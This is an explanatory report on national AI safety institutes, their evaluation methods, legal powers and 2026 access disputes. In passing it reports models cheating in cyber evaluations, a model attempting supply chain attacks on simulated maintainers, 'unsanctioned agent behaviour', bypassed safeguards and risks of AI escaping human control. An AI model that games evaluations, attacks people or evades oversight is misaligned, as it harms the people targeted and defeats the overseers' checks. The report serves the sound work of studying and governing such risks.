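# National AI safety institutes: how they evaluate AI systems and what they can contribute to red lines

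## What is an AI safety institute, and what is a red line?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States, Japan and several other countries soon followed. Most of these bodies publish their findings and give advice, but they have no power over the companies whose systems they test.

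A red line is a limit on AI that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. A government that wants to forbid a capability has to find out which AI systems have it, and AI safety institutes employ people who know how to check.

### An ordinary piece of work

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two models from OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT. The institute's staff wanted to know whether the models could break into a well-protected company network without human help. They had spent five months building a cyber range (a simulated network) called Zero Energy for the test, and expected no model released in 2026 to get through it, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

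The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for it. They had to take administrative control of the fictional company's research computers, and the testers had not planted a way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), cost $168. These results need some large qualifications, because the models ran without the safeguards that apply to public users, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models start closer to their target than the testers had intended.

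The prime minister saw the results before the public did, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, which also carried OpenAI's statement that the institute had tested a pre-release version. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, told British organisations to reassess their defences. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The intended readers also include developers, since under the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute shares its findings as appropriate with policymakers, regulators, private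 companies, foreign partners and the public.

A structured test like this is called an evaluation. It may measure what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In the founding paper, the UK government said that an evaluation is not a pass/fail exam and sets no conditions for release. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer at the end of its first year, also wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests are not "government safety certificates". This caution is justified because, although a success shows that a model has an ability, a failure may only show that the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time.

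The institutes mostly test frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, and the UK government acknowledged in 2023 that people dispute the term.

Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run them. Developers can't refuse testers access to these models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the US institute, lists an April 2026 evaluation of one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. But dangerous abilities are harder to contain in open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already made. UK AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to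 seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI cautioned that this result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps at the frontier.

### Where the institutes came from

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Governments at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI and expresses special concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it inside NIST. Japan followed in February 2024.

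*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is the standard account of this period. Its figures show that resources varied widely between the new institutes. The UK institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

In May 2024 the UK co-hosted a second summit, in Seoul. Ilott and Leung report that 28 international partners agreed there that frontier models should not show certain capabilities "without appropriate mitigations", in particular offensive capabilities relating to chemical and biological weapons, and the potential ability to evade human oversight. Sixteen companies also committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their systems. Ilott and Leung described the next job as defining "tomorrow's red lines", and said the institute was working with industry,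 academics and other governments on specific thresholds.

By November 2024, a new international network included ten institutes or equivalents. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still gave a figure of ten other countries in November 2026, but it cites an announcement of the network's launch, so the number may well be out of date.

### What the first wave had in common

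Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave". All three were part of government but had no regulatory powers. They focused on technical work and on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general.

In their analysis, these features helped the institutes. Being part of government probably helped them negotiate access to models, since a company that refused a voluntary test might later face a compulsory one. It may also have given them sensitive information that outside groups couldn't get. The technical focus helped them hire well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, at the US institute and Geoffrey Irving at the British one. Even the lack of regulatory power had advantages, because it kept the institutes small and out of political fights. It is not clear that this lack of power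 is still an advantage. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has to keep it, and Araujo and colleagues already noted the criticism that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

The three differed more in what they produced. As of October 2024, only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. Bodies outside the first wave varied even more. The European Union's AI Office is the clear exception in its powers, because it regulates the market as well as evaluating models. France's body was part of a national approach that gave more weight to innovation, and Singapore had repurposed an existing centre.

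Two years on, the first-wave description still mostly fits Britain and America. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US body remains a unit of the Commerce Department, although CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials. Both institutes still do technical evaluations, and neither has become a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, even though the government announced plans in 2024 to put it on a statutory footing. This lack of power matters in practice. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that two leading developers would not give UK AISI their new models to test.

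The feature that has changed most is the focus on safety, and the change is much clearer in the United States.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with regulation, saying "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). In December 2025 the institutes' network also replaced "safety", with "measurement, evaluation and science". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards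 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The most recent change affects only the wording, since the order's new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, as TechRadar explained in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The June 2025 change was more substantive. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre now assesses the systems of America's adversaries and the state of international competition, and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It still evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which were the core of its work under the old name.

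In Britain, the new word "security" might have implied a narrower job, because the founding paper defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, and AI safety as understanding and preventing harms from AI. But UK AISI has not limited itself to security in that sense. In November 2026, it warned the prime minister about people losing control of AI.

### Three kinds of red line

People use "red line" for limits on different things. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of one of its councils, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. Developers and governments also discuss a third kind of red line, capability thresholds.

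**A prohibited use** is a limit on what people may do with AI. For example, the EU's AI Act restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance. The rule applies to the person or organisation running the system, and authorities can punish them for breaking it as they would for other illegal conduct, usually after the event.

**A prohibited behaviour** is something an AI system must not do itself, whatever anyone has asked of it. The council's example is an AI agent that spies through webcams to help it carry out a legitimate request. The user has done nothing wrong, so punishing users would not solve the problem. The council therefore suggests that rules on behaviour may need design requirements before release as well as penalties afterwards.

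**A capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has such a level for cyber attack, labelled "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level. At launch, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. Given suitable tools and access, it could discover new flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no need for human direction at every stage. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting its stored copies and monitoring everything it does inside the company, and it released the model.

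A threshold is a red line in the strict sense only if the promised response to crossing it is to stop. When OpenAI's model crossed the threshold, the response was more protection rather than a ban. The Seoul wording similarly treats dangerous capabilities as a problem only where appropriate mitigations are missing.

The distinction matters because laboratory tests give better evidence about some of these than others. Testers can measure an ability directly, which is what a threshold requires. They can also observe behaviour fairly directly, by giving a model a chance to do something forbidden and watching whether it does. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes one of UK AISI's tests of this kind, in which a model attempted attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software.

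Testing a model gives only indirect evidence about red lines on how AI is used. It cannot show whether a police force is running a banned kind of surveillance. It could show that a system makes the surveillance cheap and accurate, or that the system's safeguards are easy to get round. Those findings are relevant to whether a ban is needed, but someone still has to judge whether the use is wrong.

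The Zero Energy result is evidence about capability. The council's list of possible limits on behaviour includes "No breaking into computer systems", and the two Astra models did break into computers, but the testers had told them to, inside a network built for the purpose. If the models had left that network and attacked somebody else's unasked, that would have been evidence about behaviour.

Some candidates also make better red lines than others. The World Economic Forum paper calls for limits that are clear enough to measure, obviously justified, and the same everywhere. By its own account, several of its examples fall short. The definition of discrimination varies between legal systems. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is harder to define than it sounds, because whether the advice is effective depends on what the user already knows.

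### Measuring, setting, enforcing, recommending

Discussion of the institutes often confuses four tasks: measuring what AI systems can do, deciding where the limit lies, making developers or users respect it, and persuading other states to adopt it. Each needs a different kind of authority. An institute with good testers can measure what systems do, but that skill doesn't give it the right to decide which risks a country should accept or the power to punish anyone. The UK government cleared up part of this confusion in 2023, when it wrote that its institute would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

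The tasks were visibly separate in London at the end of November 2026. UK AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities might, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and he quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute said it remained "highly uncertain" about this. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute's conclusion belongs with measuring, but it is a forecast based on evidence, which makes it much less certain than a count of successful runs on a cyber range.

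Burnham, not the institute, then proposed the limit that humans "must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). As a red line, this gives a tester nothing definite to look for. UK AISI may help make it more definite, as it is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Drafting standards would move the institute some way from measuring towards setting limits, even if ministers keep the final decision.

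Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but the announcement included little enforcement and no penalty for a developer that declined. Elsewhere, one body sometimes does several of the tasks. The EU's AI Office can both evaluate and regulate. OpenAI wrote its own cyber threshold, judged that Astra had reached it, and chose the safeguards that followed. This gives outsiders a good reason to want someone else to at least measure whether a model has reached the threshold.

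Burnham recommends that other states join a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign at a summit in November 2027. Better test results would strengthen his case, but other governments could accept the results and still refuse the limit. The United States may do so. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports the British proposal alongside a September post in which Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president.

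## What powers do the institutes have, and who can refuse them access?

Burnham offered AI companies independent evaluation by the British institute but left them free to decline. Most governments also rely on companies to agree to evaluation. Among the bodies in the table below, only the EU's AI Office has a legal right to examine a developer's model or the power to order a model off the market. The others test open-weight models and whatever else developers agree to show them.

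The American budget in the table comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's. That would make the British budget roughly $80 million a year. The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that it would get another £120 million. Current figures for the other bodies are scarce, so their rows mostly describe what each government first set up, with the year, and some of those arrangements may have changed. "Not found" means that no public figure or rule turned up.

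| Body | Parent body | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Right of access to models | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute | About $80m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | None; voluntary agreements | None |
| US CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Departmental mandate; founding statute not found | $10m a year; 2026 staff not found | None; voluntary agreements | None |
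| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act (2024) | Over 125 staff in 2025; 2026 figures not found | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, after release: restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision (2024) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation (2024) | S$50m for the whole centre (2022); 2026 figures not found | Not found | Not found |
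| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Not found | Not found for the institute | Not found for the institute |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government programme (2024) | C$50m over five years (2024); staff not found | Not found | Not found |
| France | Steered by the prime minister's defence secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision (2025); no separate legal entity | Not found | Not found | Not found |
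| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision (2025) | A$29.9m (2025); staff not found | Not found | Not found |
| Kenya | Government represents the country in the Network; separate institute not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme (2025) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
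| China AI Safety and Development Association | None; an association of universities, laboratories and state research bodies | Not found | Not found | Not found | None for the association |

A government can have strong powers over AI even if its institute has few. China's association has no regulatory role, but under rules from 2023 the country's internet regulator requires a security assessment and registration before companies offer many generative AI services to the public. The United States has also stopped a model from reaching users, through a body other than its testing centre.

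### Britain relies on agreements

UK AISI is a directorate of a ministry, so it has no legal identity apart from the government. The main developers let it see models before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express explained in October 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the ministry's annual report, say these early tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers have a reason to take part because they get expert testing and a private warning about weaknesses that an attacker might otherwise find first.

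Outsiders find it much harder to learn which developers take part. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Members of Parliament also had trouble meeting the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) requested a meeting in July and had received no confirmation by September, when it wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to ask that one be arranged urgently.

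This discretion may be justified, because an unreleased model is a commercial secret. But it weakens the institute's results as evidence for a red line. Readers can see which models the institute reported on, but not which ones it requested and didn't get. If a developer withheld its riskiest model, the published record would look more reassuring than it should.

### The United States has divided the work

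CAISI is AI companies' main point of contact in the US government for testing. According to NIST, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that might threaten national security. It should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for back doors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and develops test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

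A strict reading of "demonstrable" would keep CAISI quiet until very late about the danger UK AISI raised with its prime minister, that a future system would escape its makers' control. Nobody can demonstrate that danger now in the way a tester can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software. The words "such as" in the mandate do leave CAISI some room to address it.

CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because it measures the dangers of American models but must also resist heavy regulation of them by other governments. If it found that an American model had crossed a dangerous threshold, it would give those governments an argument for regulation. There's no evidence that this has changed any result, but outsiders would struggle to tell because the centre has published so little recently.

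According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head has since served as acting director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

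The centre still releases some information. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's 24 November request for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task. But the draft is guidance on method, and the complaint in Congress was about missing results for particular models.

#### The 2026 executive order

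President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. These partners might be operators of critical infrastructure, who would use the time to strengthen their defences.

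Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also rules out its use as authority to require licensing or approval of new models.

The order gives CAISI very little and doesn't name it. The departments must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among other officials when they design the process, but NIST is not on the list of those the NSA director consults about a particular model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the government's assessments may build on evaluations the centre has already done. The centre therefore keeps the unclassified work and the work on biological and chemical risks, which the order's test doesn't cover, while the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the decision about the most dangerous cyber models.

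The order has created a secret capability threshold. A model that crosses it is labelled, and its developer is invited to share it. The public can't check where the NSA has set the threshold or whether it has applied it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation, a US policy group, proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations. It acknowledges that this would take time and money, but argues that the centres already have the necessary staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision.

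The White House finalised the voluntary framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It then declined to publish the framework, and organisations from the left and the right wrote to ask for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem.

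The scheme may also not be entirely voluntary. TechTarget questioned whether companies that hold or want federal contracts would feel free to refuse. That pressure could improve participation, but only among companies that want the government's business.

#### The power to stop a model

In June 2026 the US government went beyond voluntary cooperation and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after officials found a way round the models' safeguards. The ban covered even foreigners who worked for American AI companies, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. This account comes from *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, in which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July,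 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

This comes closer to enforcing a red line than anything in the executive order, since officials found a failure and people lost access to the model. But the government had published no threshold in advance, so other developers couldn't know what would trigger the same response. The controls also depended on nationality, whereas a red line would apply to American users too.

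The administration has turned to the companies for everyday oversight. In a voluntary accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in December that an independent committee is to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027 and review whether the companies are keeping to the accord. An auditor that a company hires may get deeper access than CAISSI does, but it also has an incentive to keep that company as a client.

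### The EU can demand access

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its powers come from the AI Act of 2024. As adopted, the Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. It places heavier duties on suppliers of models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Those suppliers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. (The Act's outright bans, in Article 5, are separate and mostly concern uses of AI.)

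Enforcement normally begins with documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical records that a company has to keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including access to source code.

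After a bad result, Article 93 allows the Commission to require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access or ignores such a demand can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other institute in the table has comparable powers.

These powers have limits. The Act doesn't require the Office's approval before a release, so a company can launch a model first and face an investigation afterwards. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties apply to models on the EU market, so a company can avoid a demand for access, at least for a time, by holding the model back from Europe.

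Anthropic, for example, at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, so the AI Office would probably have had no model on the EU market to examine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, but only after months of talks, and The Next Web cited a Bloomberg report that it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA doesn't hold the AI Office's powers, so its experience doesn't show whether those powers work. It does suggest that European officials were still negotiating for access when the AI Office, part of the Commission, could in principle demand it.

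Coverage of the autumn's disputes mentions no access order, recall or fine from the AI Office. That is only weak evidence that the office hasn't used its powers, because the early steps of an investigation don't have to be public. Four months is also a short time for a regulator to build its first case.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

According to Minval Politika, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

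Anthropic then launched Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, describing it as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity. UK AISI was not among the organisations that received it. The institute had tested Mythos 5, as Ross Kelly noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and had recently published an account of that model's "unsanctioned agent behaviour", but there is no known evidence linking that publication to Anthropic's decision.

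Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment. It had said the week before that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. In a letter to the parliamentary committee, published that month and reported by The Indian Express, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Britain had therefore not been singled out. Ministers could also point to OpenAI, which had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

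The dispute widened on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their new models from British testers until US authorities had finished a review. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

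According to Reuters, the White House made the request because it wanted to be sure that the systems were secure before partners received them. The request followed a series of incidents in which AI systems had broken into real computers. A senior US official also described it as routine, telling *Politico* that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, unless the American review of Astra was already complete. The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone, while its officials played down the effect on the institute.

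The security argument has some force, since every extra organisation with access to a dangerous model could leak it. But Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, keeping British testers out dealt with only a small part of the danger.

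The White House reversed its position on 11 October, after 17 days. *The Telegraph* credited private lobbying by Narayan and said the institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher also writes that the American order had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The dates don't support this well, because Anthropic withheld that model about two weeks before anyone reported the White House request. An earlier, private request may have existed, but nobody has confirmed one.

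Narayan announced the next day that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest. He didn't name the others or say whether they included Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

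The institute has still had pre-release access at least once since then, as the Zero Energy test included a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It plans to test other companies' models on the same range, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). The results published so far cover only OpenAI's models, so they are a poor guide to whether Anthropic's newest systems have reached the same level.

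### Should access be voluntary or a legal right?

One argument for voluntary access is speed. A ministry can sign an agreement without waiting for Parliament, and its testers can ask for something different when the technology changes. A statute takes much longer to pass and amend. Frontier developers released several models in September 2026 alone, so a legal definition of what testers may see could be out of date before it took effect.

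Trust is probably the better argument. A developer that admits testers shows them an unfinished product and may have to explain how it works. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies that join the American scheme could face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. A company will be tempted to give short answers if it expects them to reach a regulator, but if it expects help, it may send its own engineers to work with the testers. Good tests often depend on such cooperation.

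The events of September weaken the argument from speed. A ministry can make this kind of arrangement quickly, but it can also collapse quickly, as this one did after a request from a third party. By the time access returned, the three models launched on 22 September had been public for 19 days, so the institute could no longer warn anyone about them before release. Access based on trust also gives testers a reason to be tactful, since they need to be invited back, and the public can't see whether tact has affected what they publish.

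A legal right of access would let an institute test a model even when its developer refuses. Suppose a government sets a red line that bans the release of any model above some level of ability in biology. If nine developers submit their models and the tenth declines, the government can't tell whether every company has complied, and the tenth model is the one it most needs to test. Earlier agreements between NIST and the companies had a similar gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that they left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. One bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain models to be evaluated before release.

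A right of access that covers every developer could also help the companies that already cooperate, because their competitors would have to accept the same delay. Some developers may welcome this. The commentator Zvi reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out five things that AI legislation should include. OpenAI has begun to allow some outside evaluators to work inside the company. But these steps are voluntary, and a company can reverse them.

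Britain's main difficulty is jurisdiction, because the leading developers are American-owned. A British law could do little more than make testing a condition of doing business in Britain. A company might respond by releasing its models there later, so the public would have to wait for the product and the institute would lose the early access it wanted. If the US government forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to submit, the company would have to break one country's law. It would probably obey the US government, which can block its exports.

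This objection is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to everything that happened in the autumn. In September the White House reportedly made only a request. A company under a legal duty in Britain would have had a reason to push back, or at least to ask for a formal order, and the American government would have had to decide whether to quarrel openly with an ally over the matter. If Anthropic itself chose to withhold Mythos 5.1, a legal right of access might have mattered even more, provided the law covered models not yet on sale in Britain.

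Another worry is that compulsion would destroy cooperation, with companies handing over only the legal minimum. To avoid this, the AI Act lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding access. Araujo and colleagues suggested that the possibility of compulsory tests helped the first institutes negotiate voluntary ones. If so, a power that an institute seldom uses would still support its agreements. The EU's experience should eventually show whether this is true, but it is too early to tell.

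Compulsory access would also require the government to protect the information it collected. The Congressional Research Service warned that sensitive details about models gathered in US federal systems would be a target for attackers. The UK government would face the same risk.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making UK AISI less dependent on early access. The institute would help build a British industry of private testing firms and set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that meet them. This would give the institute influence that the US government couldn't take away. It would not replace early access as a source of evidence, because certified firms would have no more right than the institute to see a model that a developer wants to keep private.

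On balance, a legal right of access, held in reserve, seems better than relying on goodwill alone. Britain could keep its agreements and use the law only when a developer refused. Even without such a law, a government can discourage refusal. It could decline to buy models that its institute hasn't tested, or keep them out of power stations and hospitals. It could also treat an untested model as over the threshold until the developer shows otherwise, so that developers who refuse don't benefit from the uncertainty.

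## How does an institute test an AI system?

An institute with access to a model still has to turn a general fear, such as criminals using AI to hack into hospitals, into a task that the model can pass or fail. It also has to give the model a fair chance of passing. UK AISI has published detailed accounts of this work, and one of its tests from spring 2026 shows the usual steps.

The test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to reach the final objective. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one of the models that attempted it.

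### From a fear to a published result

The institute first has to choose a model. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). The amount of computing used to train a model is one rough guide to whether it will do so. UK AISI acknowledged that its approach could miss other dangerous systems. A model may need another test after its release, for example when the developer connects it to new tools.

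Anthropic supplied a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) of Mythos Preview before release, and UK AISI later tested a newer one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer checkpoint, unlike the earlier one, completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, and that it was the first model to do so. Anyone comparing published scores therefore needs to know which checkpoint the testers had.

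Before building a task, testers need a clear idea of the harm they're looking for. They trace the steps by which an ability, such as writing code, could lead to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. UK AISI calls this risk modelling, and it often requires secret information about particular attackers. If testers are worried about inexperienced attackers, they write prompts that a beginner might write, or copy them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. If they are worried about cyber attacks in general, they need many kinds of task, because UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber security to another.

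Testers can't let a model attempt the harm itself, so they build a substitute task and ask specialists whether success on it would mean much in the real world. In 2024 UK AISI said it eventually wanted to define in advance which results would put a model above a capability threshold. This would make its tests much more useful for red lines, because if nobody has agreed what a worrying score is, a developer can always argue afterwards that its score doesn't count.

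The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers rewrite the prompts, adjust the model's settings, or train it further on examples from the field. They may also need to remove or bypass its safeguards. They usually build scaffolding, software around the model that lets it use tools, manage files and try again after an error. UK AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker might. Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if testers do the tuning on the same tasks they later score. UK AISI therefore uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

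Five models attempted The Last Ones, five times each. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and testers count them to measure how much computing it has used. The models learned whether they had finished the task but received no hints about partial progress. Testers repeat the attempts because a model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, although five attempts still leave a wide margin of error. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running until the results are stable.

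Scoring a range is fairly easy, since software can record how many of the 32 steps a model completed. Written answers are harder to score. Experts write a marking scheme, another AI model applies it, and staff calibrate that model's marks against those of human experts. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score but show less of what a model can do.

A score can also mislead anyone who hasn't read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes UK AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts, which found refusals and faults in tool use. A model that refuses a task scores nothing on it but may still be able to do it. Some successes are doubtful too, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Many transcripts run to dozens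 of pages, so the institute has built software that helps staff find the passages to read closely.

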